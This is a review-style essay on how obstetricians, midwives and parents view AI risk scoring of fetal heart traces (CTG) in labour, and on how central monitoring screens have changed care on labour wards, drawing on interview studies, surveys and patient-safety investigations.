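Participants cared most about fast, accurate risk assessments. One obstetrician called obstetrics "probably the single most risk averse specialty" and wanted no risk rather than low risk. Reasons included concern for patients and fear of lawsuits. The midwives also hoped for earlier warnings. One wanted software that could identify a baby who would need help, perhaps before labour, to spare the mother 24 hours of labour before a caesarean she would have anyway. Another wanted it to catch something that staff had missed.

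Current software may not be accurate enough to meet these hopes. Many and Many (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, reviewed research from the past decade and reported that AI on CTG in labour had an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.70. AUROC is the chance that the software gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen baby who came to harm than to a randomly chosen baby who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. Many and Many call the results modest and say they overlap with the variation between clinicians. One of the English obstetricians said that AI "proven" to be more accurate than humans would give clinicians confidence, but these figures do not show that such a system exists for labour.

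Participants also wanted assessments that fit the individual woman. One obstetrician complained that staff interpret the trace first and only then consider her temperature, the progress of labour and any meconium. They preferred a single score that combined everything, and another obstetrician asked for "the whole clinical picture". OxSys is designed to give a combined score.

A combined score makes it easy to count the same fact twice. Suppose the software has already raised the score because of thick meconium in the waters. If an obstetrician sees the high score and then becomes more worried because of the meconium, they will overestimate the danger. To avoid this, the obstetrician needs to know which facts the score includes, and ideally how much each one contributed.

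A midwife doing a doctorate on continuity of care thought that software could supply only part of what personal care requires. The midwife described an "artistry" in getting to know a woman, noticing that something about her is slightly different and perhaps acting on instinct. Such observations can contain information about the baby that the software lacks, but they are hard for a colleague to check.

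In *What is the future of artificial intelligence in obstetrics?*, Fischer, Rietveld and colleagues (2023) interviewed thirteen Dutch gynaecologists about hypothetical scenarios in which a hospital had adopted an AI model. The gynaecologists expected the model to find complex patterns, save time and reduce the influence of context on decisions. They valued its ability to take in many factors, but thought that only humans should consider certain contextual factors.

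There can be good reasons for this division, which Fischer and colleagues call a paradox. A woman's strong wish to avoid surgery matters to the decision about a caesarean, but it is not evidence about whether her baby is short of oxygen. A score that included her wish would mix an estimate of the baby's condition with a judgement about what to do. But leaving context to clinicians also leaves room for the influences that the gynaecologists hoped AI would reduce.

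### Who built the software, and how

The English participants were largely indifferent to whether a university or a private company had developed the tool. A midwife said it would not matter "as long as it works and it's reliable", and an obstetrician said almost the same. Some thought a company could afford to build something better, while others trusted Oxford for its reputation and its connection with Dawes and Redman, who created the computerised analysis used before labour. Both views were about which developer would produce the more reliable tool. Several participants thought a public developer might reassure patients, and one said a tool that a British university had tested on women like them would be easier to "sell to patients".

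Participants cared much more about how the developers had done their research. One midwife wanted to know "what ethics, what cohort, what population size", and when the tool would not work. An obstetrician asked for its sensitivity and specificity for detecting hypoxia, its margins of error, the number of traces it had analysed, and examples of difficult cases where it had helped. Another obstetrician pointed out that developing a technology is different from showing that it improves outcomes in a clinic. Several participants also wanted to know that the research had ethical approval.

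The quality of research on a tool is hard to separate from who developed it, because developers often choose what to test and which results to publish. Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026), in *Risks of automation in medicine*, write that claims of extraordinary AI performance far outnumber negative results, which researchers hardly ever publish. Clinicians who read only the published studies of a tool may therefore overestimate it. A company's financial interest is one reason for caution, but universities also want their inventions to succeed.

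The English participants wanted transparency about the research behind the tool. The Dutch gynaecologists wanted validation too, but they also wanted to understand which parameters the model used and how these affected its predictions. Fischer and colleagues see this as another paradox, because the gynaecologists expected AI to be useful by exceeding human abilities but still wanted to understand it.

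The two wishes are partly compatible. A doctor can understand that fever and a rising baseline increased a score without being able to calculate the score. The wishes are harder to reconcile when the doctor cannot check the important factor by eye, as with OxSys's decelerative capacity. Answers to the English participants' questions about the research would then be more useful than an explanation of the individual score.

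### Final responsibility

Many of the English participants said they should remain responsible for decisions even if AI made them more confident. One obstetrician said, "Ultimately it's our brain that thinks what is right for the patient," and added that clinicians have to take the responsibility. Another thought nobody could rely on the software completely, because in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay'".

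Dlugatch and colleagues infer that clinicians want epistemic reliance on the software rather than epistemic trust, which would also involve expecting good will or honesty from it. They support this by noting that participants did not care who had built the tool or whether the builder wanted to make a profit. They also argue that clinicians keep their epistemic authority. On their account, treating AI as an authority would mean being prepared to change one's beliefs because of its output, whereas participants would only consider a reliable output when making their own decisions.

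The researchers suggest that this attitude might partly dispel concerns about clinicians deferring to AI. They add that nobody yet knows whether clinicians would keep the attitude once they were using such tools.

The interviews support the claim about responsibility better than the claim about authority. An obstetrician who orders a caesarean after every alarm, without reading the trace, is still legally responsible for each operation. The remark about court shows that this obstetrician would not expect to escape blame by citing the computer, but not that they would form an independent opinion before looking at the score. Fear of lawsuits could even encourage deference, since ignoring a recorded alarm might be hard to defend if the baby was later found to be injured.

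A demand for proof of reliability also doesn't show that clinicians would keep judging each case for themselves. Participants who would accept an output once they were satisfied with the research might be letting it replace their own reasons, as Zagzebski recommends. In that case, they would still decide which software to believe, but would then defer to it on each trace. To find out, an interviewer could ask what they would conclude if they read a trace as normal and a well-tested program put the baby at high risk. Dlugatch and colleagues report no answers to this question.

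The claim that participants did not want trust also needs qualifying. They may have expected only accuracy from the software, but they expected the people who developed and tested it to act ethically, although they did not mind whether the developers worked for a university or a company.

### Whether clinicians can check a system's reliability

Participants wanted to examine the evidence for themselves. Dlugatch and colleagues ask how well people without AI expertise could do this, and call for research on how accurately clinicians judge new systems. The questions participants said they would ask were sensible, but the answers could easily mislead them.

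OxSys drew on data from 60,000 births. If 20 babies in every 10,000 are dangerously short of oxygen, as in the invented example used earlier, those births include only 120 such babies. A system's ability to recognise danger depends heavily on how many of these cases it has learned from. The developers could get more cases by counting milder problems as harm, but the software would then learn to predict something less serious. A clinician should therefore ask how many babies in the data came to harm and what the developers counted as harm.

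Sensitivity and specificity need similar care. Serious harm is so rare that nearly all the alarms from a tool with 90% specificity will be false. An obstetrician who hears "90% specificity" may not realise this and may reasonably think the tool is good.

Experience with a tool does not easily make up for poor statistics. The Dutch gynaecologists said they would need successful personal experience with AI before they trusted it. At the assumed rate of harm, a midwife who cared for 50 women in labour each year would see one baby in danger every ten years. The midwife would mostly get correct reassurance and false alarms from the tool, and would learn little from these about whether it detects danger. This experience would still help to find practical faults, such as a report that arrives too late or a sensor that keeps losing the signal.

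Surveys that ask clinicians to rate their own knowledge of AI measure their confidence, not their ability to judge a system. Alazrae’i, Abu Mahfouz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Readiness Regarding AI Among Obstetrics and Gynecology*, surveyed trainees in Jordan about their knowledge of AI and their readiness for it. To measure the ability to judge a system, researchers could give clinicians the results of several real evaluations and ask which tool they would adopt.

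Perhaps individual clinicians should not have to do all this. Doctors usually depend on regulators, trials and professional guidelines to show that a drug works, and Fischer and colleagues conclude that the same means can build trust in AI. Dlugatch and colleagues say that clinicians want to check AI personally partly because there is no reliable and widely accepted process for validating it in medicine. If there were, clinicians could concentrate on questions they are well placed to judge, such as whether the women in the studies resemble the women on their ward, or the midwife's question about when the tool would not work.

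### What mothers and birth parents expect

The same researchers had earlier interviewed seventeen mothers and birth parents in England who were pregnant or had given birth in the previous two years. These interviews, described in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2023), also used an imagined version of OxSys. The interviewer first described the software without saying who was developing it or where its data came from, to see whether participants would raise these issues without prompting.

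Unlike the clinicians, the parents cared who had built the tool. They associated universities with the public good and companies with profit, and they saw this as a moral difference. Lily, one of the mothers, found a university more reassuring than Google because she thought university researchers were interested in mothers' health. But many participants would also accept a tool already in everyday use in the NHS, because they assumed somebody had shown it to be beneficial. Mary said she would trust a tool for this reason, "maybe naively".

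The parents expected the health service to have checked a tool before they encountered it, whereas the clinicians wanted to check it themselves. If a hospital buys software that its staff are not equipped to evaluate, the parents' confidence in it may be misplaced, although nobody has deceived them.

Several parents worried about biased data. They knew from news reports that women from some ethnic minorities are more likely to die in pregnancy or childbirth, and they feared that a system trained mostly on other women would be less accurate for them. Taylor preferred universities to companies but pointed out that good intentions would not improve the data, so a university's tool could be just as biased. Others thought that AI could reduce bias. Jennifer's impressions from her appointments had varied with who she saw, and she liked the idea of an assessment based on data rather than one person's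 opinion.

When the interviewer asked whom they would believe if a clinician and the AI disagreed, the participants overwhelmingly chose the clinician. They cited the clinician's experience and ability to see them and understand what had happened that day. One worried that the software might mistake her nervousness for distress. Participants also wanted someone who could talk with them, reassure them and perhaps hold their hand.

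Taylor's experience, which involved no AI, shows that having a human make the final decision does not guarantee this kind of care. Taylor had asked for extra monitoring from week 37 instead of an induction at around week 39. The junior doctors found the request reasonable every time, but a consultant who had never met Taylor refused it, apparently because of hospital policy. Taylor wanted to understand the decision and take part in it, and a consultant who applies a policy without meeting the patient can prevent that just as a computer can.

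The parents' preference for a clinician also depends on the clinician having something to add. If the doctor only repeats what the software shows, the woman hears it from a person but does not get the second judgement she expected.

### What the developers discussed afterwards

Both sets of interviews led to workshops with the people developing OxSys. After the interviews with parents, the team considered whether it could correct for bias in the data, keep re-evaluating the model and show the system's confidence level for different populations. The team also discussed which partners should help finance OxSys. Ideas for the display included traffic-light colours and a way for users to focus on particular parts of the risk analysis. The team also considered whether the software could account for how each woman feels about the risks of forceps or a caesarean.

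That last idea would need careful design, for the reason given earlier about how the Dutch doctors divided context. A woman's tolerance of risk should change the point at which staff recommend an operation, but not the estimate of danger to her baby. If the software changed only the colour on the screen, a midwife might mistake a difference in preferences for a difference in the baby's condition.

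The workshop after the clinicians' interviews dealt more with everyday use. The team discussed how to show that OxSys was more accurate than current practice and how to explain this to clinicians. It considered a function that would use questions to prompt clinicians to think about various risk factors, a round-the-clock call centre and a training budget. It also discussed calling OxSys a "decision-support" tool instead of "AI", because people might take "AI" to mean an autonomous agent.

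Dlugatch and colleagues present these as topics for discussion, not as changes the developers had made. Questions about risk factors might lead a midwife to notice something the score had missed. A new name might correct a misunderstanding about what the tool is for, but it would not change how accurate the tool is or how well a clinician can check it.

### Midwives and obstetricians

The English interviews provide only limited evidence that midwives and obstetricians want different things from AI, and Dlugatch and colleagues leave a closer comparison to further research. The two groups might be expected to differ because midwives stay with the woman throughout labour, while obstetricians often arrive only after somebody has become concerned.

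The quotations in the 2024 paper differ somewhat between obstetricians and midwives. Both quoted statements about final responsibility came from obstetricians, as did the requests for a score that included the whole clinical picture. The remarks about relationships and instinct came from a midwife. But midwives also hoped for earlier warnings, and one asked some of the most searching questions about the research. These patterns could easily be accidental, because there were only five midwives and the researchers selected the quotations.

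A survey in Germany suggests that many midwives are unsure about AI. *Digital maternity care in Germany* (Griewing, Teske and colleagues, 2026) reports complete answers from 67 midwives and 62 midwifery students, of whom only 38.8% could imagine using AI in midwifery or obstetrics in the future. More could imagine using telemonitoring (51.2%), an electronic maternity record (67.4%) or the general electronic patient record (72.1%).

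| Technology | Could imagine using it | Average answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic patient record | 72.1% | 3.84 |
| Electronic maternity record | 67.4% | 3.71 |
| Telemonitoring | 51.2% | 3.57 |
| AI | 38.8% | 3.17 |

The average score for AI was 3.17, slightly above the middle of the scale, and Griewing and colleagues report that agreement was more common than disagreement for all four technologies. The low figure for AI therefore does not mean that the other respondents rejected it. Only about half of the respondents knew of AI being used in other areas of healthcare, and fewer knew of uses in midwifery, so many may have had no clear picture of what they would be agreeing to. The question was also about AI in general and did not mention CTG.

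The sample was not representative either. The researchers recruited at a midwifery congress and through professional networks, which probably attracted people interested in digital tools, and nearly half of the respondents were students. If experienced midwives with less interest in technology are more doubtful, the true level of support is lower than 38.8%.

Other research on midwives' attitudes also relies heavily on students. Giaxi, Vivilaki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Midwifery*, searched three databases for studies of AI use in midwifery or midwives' views of it, and found only eight that met their criteria. Three of the eight were about students in Turkey. In one, a survey of 240 midwifery and 240 nursing students, those who saw AI as a threat to their occupation tended to be more anxious about it. In another, more innovative students had more favourable attitudes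 to AI. In the third, researchers interviewed 17 midwifery students about using ChatGPT in their education.

The English clinicians, by contrast, did not raise the fear that AI would replace them. They may have felt safer than students because they already had careers, but the interviewer had also described a tool for supporting decisions, which may have given them less reason to worry about their jobs. Neither finding shows how a midwife would react to a particular alarm.

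### Whether attitudes predict conduct

People can sincerely describe how they work and still act differently, and interviews about existing CTG provide some evidence of this. Blanco Gutiérrez, Bozhilova and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional dynamics and care disparities in intrapartum electronic fetal monitoring*, interviewed thirteen midwives, three student midwives and two obstetricians in the UK about possible bias in reading and acting on traces. They used short scenarios based on women's real experiences so that participants could discuss bias without having to start with their own behaviour.

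Some participants said a woman's background had no effect on how they read the trace. One midwife insisted that staff considered only the CTG and the clinical background. But another midwife said a senior doctor often has a plan already and the CTG feeds into it. She or he thought a clearly normal or pathological trace left little room for choice, but in the "middle ground you can make a CTG what you want". One obstetrician said that if a woman was very keen on a vaginal birth, a doctor might look at the positive features of an abnormal trace.

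One midwife described looking after all women in labour in the same way. But the same midwife said that staff might be more inclined to call a trace suspicious if the woman wanted a caesarean anyway, and would expect a Black African woman whose cervix was dilating slowly to reach the pushing stage quickly. The midwife may still have sincerely believed in treating all women equally.

There is reason to be cautious about the claim that clinicians will keep their authority over AI. An obstetrician who values independent judgement could see a high risk score and then find worrying features in an ambiguous trace because the score had suggested them. The obstetrician would correctly remember having read the trace. A doctor who already wants to wait could also dismiss a correct alarm and call this clinical judgement.

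Another midwife had heard of colleagues taking women with a worrying trace to theatre sooner if the women needed an interpreter, to allow extra time for communication. The operation note would still list fetal distress as the reason. Software trained on such notes could learn to associate a trace with more danger than the baby had faced. This would be what Begley and colleagues call an inherited defeater.

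Participants also disagreed about whether staff should consider social factors when they interpret a trace. One midwife thought that a woman's country of birth, immigration status and income were relevant to her wider care but not to reading the trace. Another taught colleagues to keep ethnicity and deprivation in mind because both are linked to worse outcomes for women and their babies. Such knowledge can make staff more alert to neglect, but it can also encourage stereotypes. Developers who want to personalise a risk score will have to decide whether to include such factors, and the clinicians they consult may not agree.

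These interviews are limited evidence of what clinicians do. Participants recalled events or passed on what they had heard, and nobody compared their accounts with what happened on the ward. The convenience sample included only two obstetricians, so it mostly reflects midwives' views of how both professions behave.

In the German survey, about 73% of respondents used digital messengers at work, mostly WhatsApp, and 43% said they had concerns about doing so. Even if every non-user had concerns, at least 16% of the whole sample must have used messengers despite their concerns. Nearly half gave the lack of an alternative as a reason for using them. A midwife with doubts about AI might similarly use it if the hospital installed it and the alternative took longer.

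### Interviews after using a tool

The study that comes closest to being about actual users is of Fit4Labour, another tool from the Oxford group. According to the Health Research Authority's *Fit4Labour app*, the tool runs on a tablet, collects data wirelessly from standard CTG monitors and gives a report after 60 minutes. It combines the trace with the mother's medical history to estimate how well the baby is likely to cope with labour.

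*Multicentre Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool for Labour* (Tome, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the tool with 26 staff at three UK hospitals. Seven midwives and five doctors in Oxford helped develop the design, then 14 staff in Birmingham and Buckinghamshire tested a version that was no longer being changed. They worked through scenarios and rated how easy the tool was to use, while the researchers timed their tasks and held interviews and focus groups. The tool met the usual benchmark for usability at both of the later hospitals. Staff thought it supported their decisions, left them their autonomy and gave them a shared language for discussing risk.

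A shared language could help a midwife persuade a busy obstetrician to come. It could also make disagreement harder to voice if everyone starts from the same number. Scenarios cannot show whether either happens in practice, because participants are not responsible for a real baby and have not spent months dealing with the tool's false alarms. They can show that staff understand the screen and can finish a task quickly. Tome and colleagues leave the effect on outcomes to a prospective study.

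The Oxford group's involvement in so much of this research is another reason for caution. Georgieva is an author of the interviews with clinicians and parents, the study of bias and the evaluation of Fit4Labour. This lets the developers learn directly from clinicians, but independent researchers might recruit different people or ask less comfortable questions. In March 2026, *Clinician Attitudes Toward Digital Decision-Support Tools for Fetal Monitoring*, a notice from the British Maternal and Fetal Medicine Society, announced another Oxford study, a survey of attitudes to such tools.

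Staff have used AI-driven CTG during real labours, but no interviews with them appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Baylor College of Medicine's *AI used to reduce intrapartum stillbirths and early neonatal deaths in Malawi* describes the use of PeriGen's AI monitoring system in Malawi, where there are too few midwives to monitor every baby closely. For a midwife there, the alternative to the software may be very little monitoring rather than a colleague's careful reading of the trace. That midwife could reasonably respond to its alarms on weaker evidence than the English participants wanted, because ignoring the software might mean that nobody notices the baby's heart slowing.

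## How monitors change work on the labour ward

Interviews about an imagined tool don't show what clinicians do with a real one, so researchers have spent hundreds of hours on labour wards and have asked staff and women about the monitors they already know. Almost none of these monitors used AI. The monitors recorded a CTG trace and showed it at the bedside or on screens elsewhere, and people interpreted it. Some could also run a simple computer analysis or sound an alarm when the heart rate crossed a set limit.

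These studies can show what happens when staff can constantly check information about a baby without being with the woman. They can't show whether a midwife would follow a wrong risk score, because an ordinary trace doesn't include a recommendation. AI-driven CTG would probably appear on the same screens, and the same shortage of time and fear of lawsuits would affect how staff used it. Its effects could also be stronger, because anyone can read "high risk" without the skill and reasoning needed to interpret a trace.

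### Decisions away from the bedside

In 2016, an Australian hospital installed central monitoring, which sends CTG traces from the bedside to screens elsewhere. *I'm not doing what I should be doing as a midwife* (Small, Sidebotham and colleagues, 2021) examines how this changed what staff did to keep women and babies safe. The researchers observed work on the ward and gathered information from 50 midwifery and obstetric staff. They used institutional ethnography, which traces what people do in their jobs back to the policies, forms and guidelines that lead them to work that way.

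After the system was installed, staff made some decisions with incomplete clinical information. A doctor at a central screen can see a baby's heart slow down, but not that the woman has just rolled onto her back or that the sensor has slipped. Midwives reported that colleagues intervened more often because they could see the trace at the central station. They also said that both they and the women were more anxious.

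*My whole room went into chaos because of that thing* (Small, Sidebotham and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiences of 34 midwives and midwifery students at a hospital with central monitoring. Colleagues who had seen something worrying on a screen often came into the birth room when the midwife had not asked for help. The midwives called this "being K2ed", after a brand of monitoring system. Participants said these visits disrupted their clinical work and undermined communication. To prevent them, midwives did extra documentation, presumably to show anyone watching the screen that they had noticed the problem. This took time they could have spent with the woman.

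An uninvited visit sometimes helps, because the midwife may have missed something and a second reader is useful only if that reader can speak up. A study based on midwives' experiences is likely to record the disruption more fully than the occasions when a colleague was right. The reported rise in interventions was the midwives' impression, not a count of operations before and after 2016. Small and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support installing central monitoring or continuing to use it. Their interviews alone could not establish that, but the researchers also point out how little evidence there is that these systems are safe. The Burnet Institute's *Dr Kirsten Small* describes Small as a retired obstetrician whose research interests include getting hospitals to drop low-value practices.

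The midwife in the room can check what the trace seems to show by taking the mother's pulse, feeling a contraction with a hand or adjusting the sensor. The doctor at the screen relies on the trace alone, as do any colleagues looking at other screens.

Central monitoring can also cause the opposite problem, in which nobody comes. *Suitability of equipment and technology used for continuous fetal heart rate monitoring* (2021), by England's national patient-safety investigator, HSSIB, draws on visits and staff interviews at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, and on earlier investigations of deaths and injuries. Staff had believed that someone senior was watching the central screens and would tell them if anything was wrong, but this was often untrue. None of the five trusts had a policy on central monitoring. A senior member of staff at one said, "It's everyone's responsibility,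 isn't it?" Another trust thought it had a document setting out who was responsible for what, but discovered that it didn't when it tried to send a copy.

An additional screen could make care less safe. In an invented example, a midwife working alone notices 90% of dangerous changes in a trace. Once there is a central screen, the midwife expects colleagues to be watching, checks less often and notices 75%. The colleagues look up only occasionally and catch 40% of the changes the midwife misses, which adds 10 percentage points. Together they notice 85%, fewer than the midwife did alone.

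HSSIB describes a death involving a mother at high risk of complications and a baby with a known genetic disorder. Staff reviewed the trace outside the labour room and failed to consider all the risk factors. The hospital knew about the disorder, but nothing on the screen reminded staff of it. HSSIB also found that manufacturers had designed these systems mainly to archive traces, and that the screens were largely a by-product. Hospitals had begun using the systems for supervision without deciding how to do so.

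Even so, reading a trace need not be one person's job. THIS Institute's *Why is safety in intrapartum electronic fetal monitoring so hard?* describes 325 hours of observation and 23 interviews in three UK maternity units. It concludes that monitoring is a collective process that depends on individual skill, staffing, equipment, teamwork and how easily people can voice a concern. It also warns that asking a colleague for a second opinion may not fully make up for fatigue and pressure. Romijn, Bakker and Teunissen (2023), in *Cardiotocography in practice*, reached a similar view from interviews and focus groups with 43 obstetricians, midwives, nurses and junior doctors in Amsterdam. How these clinicians used CTG depended on their own knowledge and beliefs, on collaboration within and between shifts, and on the equipment and culture of the workplace. Romijn and colleagues want teams to share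 responsibility for interpreting the trace and acting on it. Staff in the English hospitals had assumed they shared this responsibility but had not agreed who would do what.

### Attention to the screen

De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, spent 121 hours observing a large American labour ward in 2018 and 2019, and recorded interviews with six key staff. A nurse going to get food would ask a colleague to "watch" a patient, which meant keeping an eye on the patient's trace from the desk. The researchers saw monitor screens everywhere they went, including the staff meeting room.

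Some of the obstetricians remembered working without central screens, when they had to go to the bedside even to read an electronic trace because the machine printed it there. One said that central monitoring had "removed human beings from the bedside". Another described doctors and nurses sitting in the room with the screens, agreeing that everything was fine and continuing to type, so that nobody had to go in and speak to the patient.

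A nurse who had been too busy to write notes on time could also scroll back through the recorded trace and fill them in later. De Vries and colleagues found it hard to distinguish these notes from ones written as events happened. A reviewer could therefore read a complete set of hourly entries and wrongly infer that someone had looked at the trace every hour.

Jepsen, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *The overuse of intrapartum cardiotocography (CTG) for low-risk women*, held five focus groups with 31 midwives and three students in Denmark, Norway, Australia and New Zealand. Midwives in all four countries said that CTG served as a "babysitter" on busy wards. A midwife would start the recording, leave to look after someone else and return now and then to check it. Everyone in the groups thought this was wrong. A New Zealand midwife described coming back to a terrible trace that nobody had looked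 at, and an Australian pointed out that the machine could make a perfect recording of a dying baby.

*The birthing room and its influence*, an interview study of Swedish midwives, found that CTG partly compensated for a midwife's absence from the room by letting staff observe the baby's condition from the office. CTG also displayed the workings of the woman's body there. Midwives often had to leave her to join discussions in the office, where staff made many of the decisions about her labour.

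A midwife can stay in the room but attend mainly to the monitor. In *Tending to the machine* (Fox, Coddington and colleagues, 2024), women who had given birth in Australia within the past five years answered open questions about how staff had monitored their babies. Many described midwives who put the monitor first, which Fox and colleagues call "midwifing the monitor". Some doctors came in, looked at the trace and left without speaking to the women. In Canada, *Using Institutional Ethnography to Explicate the Everyday Realities of Nurses’ Work* (Kelly, Quance and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes nursing care in labour as increasingly focused on technology.

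Some of this attention goes to keeping the signal rather than interpreting it. A sensor on the abdomen slips when a woman moves, so staff asked women to change position or keep still. One woman said keeping still made the pain worse. Others felt that midwives were concentrating on getting a good recording when the women needed physical and emotional support. A nurse-midwife on the American ward called it a "gift" to look after a woman without continuous monitoring, because there was no monitor to keep adjusting.

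Better sensors might help with this. Fox, Coddington and Scarf (2021) asked midwives about wired CTG and then about a beltless wireless monitor, which an Australian hospital had tried on 110 women in labour. But HSSIB found that wireless sensors had caused their own problems in English hospitals, such as losing the signal when the woman went into the bathroom. AI-driven CTG needs a good signal too, and a risk score that disappears whenever the sensor slips could give staff another reason to ask the woman not to move.

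None of these studies compared the time midwives spent with women before and after a new monitor arrived, although the INFANT trial of computer support did measure midwives' presence.

### Why midwives use CTG against the guidelines

Guidelines in all four countries represented in the focus groups recommend listening to the baby's heart at intervals when the woman is at low risk. Jepsen and colleagues cite Norwegian figures showing that 82% of low-risk women nevertheless had a CTG on admission, and that only 53% were monitored by listening at intervals during labour. The midwives in the focus groups knew the recommendations but had other reasons for using CTG.

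One of the main reasons for using a monitor was to have a record. When a midwife listens with a handheld device and writes down the heart rate, nobody else can check it later, but a monitor's trace can be shown to a doctor, a manager or a court. Midwives in every group talked about protecting themselves legally. A team leader had reprimanded one New Zealand midwife in front of the woman in labour for monitoring in a way that would not stand up in court. In Denmark, parents whose baby was born short of oxygen had complained that they did not hear the heartbeat during labour, because the midwife had used a Pinard, a listening trumpet.

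Some midwives also started CTG because they expected the doctor to order it anyway. Others did so because the machine was already in the room, or because someone had apparently stolen the handheld devices. An Australian midwife used to move all the CTG machines out of the rooms before going home, and found them back in place the next morning.

Jepsen and colleagues interpret these accounts using actor-network theory, a sociological approach that considers how objects as well as people influence what happens. They describe themselves as critical of routine CTG and asked mostly about listening at intervals, which may have encouraged participants to criticise the machine. But the groups did not all agree. Midwives on high-technology wards wanted CTG and missed it when it was absent, while a Norwegian midwife reported feeling very nervous when using it. Workplace habits seem to affect which method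 feels safe.

Once a woman is on CTG, she often stays on it. A longer recording is more likely to include a small dip in the baby's heart rate, which is then a reason to keep recording. *Facilitators and barriers to the practice of intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring* (MacLellan, Ade and colleagues, 2026) draws on 313 hours that a researcher spent in 11 maternity units in England and Wales. On some wards, staff used risk assessments during labour to check whether listening at intervals was still appropriate, but not whether a woman on CTG still needed it. Listening at intervals was so uncommon that the researcher saw only 13 midwives do it during labour.

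Women had little say in how they were monitored. *The social organisation of decision-making about intrapartum fetal monitoring* (Small, Sidebotham and colleagues, 2022) reports that CTG was mostly started by midwives, who were complying with mandatory hospital policy and were reluctant to tell women that they had a choice. Small and colleagues traced this partly to documents from outside the hospital. A national guideline, a Cochrane evidence review and the largest randomised trial of CTG in labour all assumed that clinicians would choose the method. Another paper by the same team, *Midwives must, obstetricians may*, examines the policies that organise monitoring work, and its title suggests that these policies treat the two professions differently.

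Policy can also reduce reliance on a machine. The American ward's electronic records used to order continuous monitoring for every woman on admission. A committee of midwives, nurses and obstetricians had the default changed to listening at intervals, so that a clinician who wanted CTG had to select a risk factor to justify it. Listening at intervals then became more common for suitable women. In two of the units that MacLellan and colleagues studied, a senior midwife was always on shift to coordinate the midwife-led area, and staff there reliably listened at intervals. At another site, a consultant obstetrician regularly asked why women without risk factors were on CTG.

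The English clinicians who discussed OxSys wanted to know a tool's limits before they relied on it, but these midwives often used CTG despite knowing its limits. Telling staff how often a risk score is wrong may therefore have little effect if the hospital's defaults, managers and lawyers all favour using it.

### When staff believe the trace over the woman

A woman in labour usually knows when she is having a contraction. One woman in the Australian survey said her midwife doubted she was having contractions because the machine showed none, until a second midwife felt her abdomen and confirmed them. This mistake can affect how the woman feels about her care. It can also affect how staff judge the baby's condition, because nobody can reliably tell a late deceleration from an early one if the machine misses contractions.

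Monitoring can also fail to show that a baby is in trouble. One woman in the survey reported that continuous CTG had shown nothing unusual, yet her baby was born with an Apgar score of zero (the score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10) and needed four minutes of resuscitation. HSSIB heard of a machine that had printed the mother's heart rate in place of the baby's. Staff realised this only when the printing continued after the baby had died.

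Fox and colleagues received 861 valid responses but did not count how many women described each problem. They recruited through social media, which probably attracted women with strong feelings about monitoring, and 72% of respondents had a university or other tertiary education. Four of the six researchers are midwives, and all six favour supporting the natural process of birth. The women also described only what they could see, and a midwife looking at a monitor may be thinking hard about the woman. The survey is good evidence that such problems occur and of how women experience them, but not of how common they are.

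Midwives, too, sometimes found that doctors believed the trace over them. A New Zealand midwife said that without a trace, doctors have to take your word for it. A Norwegian midwife said that doctors were legally supposed to trust the midwife's word but in practice did not. An obstetrician on the American ward put this down to unfamiliarity rather than disrespect. Almost 40 doctors covered the low-risk women there, working with about 200 nurses, many of them recently hired. A doctor could not get to know all the nurses well enough to judge who listened accurately, but could use the trace to form an opinion without relying on what a nurse had heard.

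This is a sensible use of a record, but the record is less objective than it seems. Another obstetrician on the ward described a study in which experts read a set of traces, then read them again six months later with a different outcome attached. When told that the baby had done badly, experts who had approved of the care now thought the staff should have acted differently. So a trace that someone keeps as legal protection could be used against them.

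In surveys, most clinicians have denied always putting the trace first. *Professionals' views of fetal monitoring during labour* (Smith, Begley and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 11 studies with 1,194 participants. In a 2001 survey of 446 midwives in Northern Ireland, 85% disagreed that they would always trust the CTG over their own observations, as did 80% of midwives and doctors in a smaller survey published in 2011. But that statement is easy to reject, because even a midwife who follows the trace nineteen times out of twenty can truthfully deny always trusting it. Both surveys also relied on what clinicians said about themselves.

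### What staff knew about their machines

Clinicians in the OxSys interviews asked searching questions about a tool that did not yet exist, while HSSIB's investigators looked at what staff knew about equipment they had used for years. Midwives could operate the basic functions of a CTG machine, but the investigators described their deeper knowledge as poor at every site they visited. Some midwives could not say what the abbreviations on the screen stood for or how to start the computer analysis. Several had to switch a machine off and on again to find out whether the alarm limits returned to the factory settings. At one hospital, staff demonstrating a function could not get it to work because they did not know about a piece of information it needed.

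One manufacturer had exclusive rights to Dawes-Redman, the program for checking traces before labour. Other companies sold their own programs, based on different data. The investigators also found that many people, across many maternity departments, believed any computer analysis on a CTG machine was Dawes-Redman. They compared this to calling every vacuum cleaner a Hoover. National guidance had made the confusion worse by naming Dawes-Redman when it recommended computer analysis.

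Mistaking one program for another matters because the evidence for Dawes-Redman is about that program's criteria, database and errors. A midwife who has read that evidence may apply it to the machine in the room when that machine runs a different program. A good track record cannot justify believing an output unless the clinician knows which system produced it.

If an ordinary setting on the monitor is wrong, a doctor can follow the rules for interpreting the trace perfectly and still be wrong about the baby. One function adds 20 beats a minute to a heart rate so that staff can tell the traces of twins apart. If someone switches it on by accident, a normal baseline of 145 appears as 165, which is red in NICE's table. In other incidents, staff had set the wrong paper speed. At twice the normal speed, a dip lasting 30 seconds takes up as much paper as a one-minute dip would at normal speed.

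None of the five trusts checked whether staff were competent to operate CTG machines, although some had such checks for blood-sugar meters. Three of the trusts assumed that staff were competent because they used the machines every day. On several visits, staff told the investigators that "a CTG machine is a CTG machine". When new machines arrived, the manufacturer usually gave a group session of 30 to 45 minutes. Annual training tested how well midwives interpreted traces, and doctors were often too busy to attend.

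These findings weaken clinicians' claim that they can judge a tool's limits, but they do not refute it. Operating a machine and evaluating the research behind it are different skills, and someone who struggles with the controls may still understand sensitivity very well. The investigators did not test staff on research evidence or report what proportion made each mistake. They also chose the subject because CTG equipment kept coming up in investigations of deaths and injuries, so they were looking for problems.

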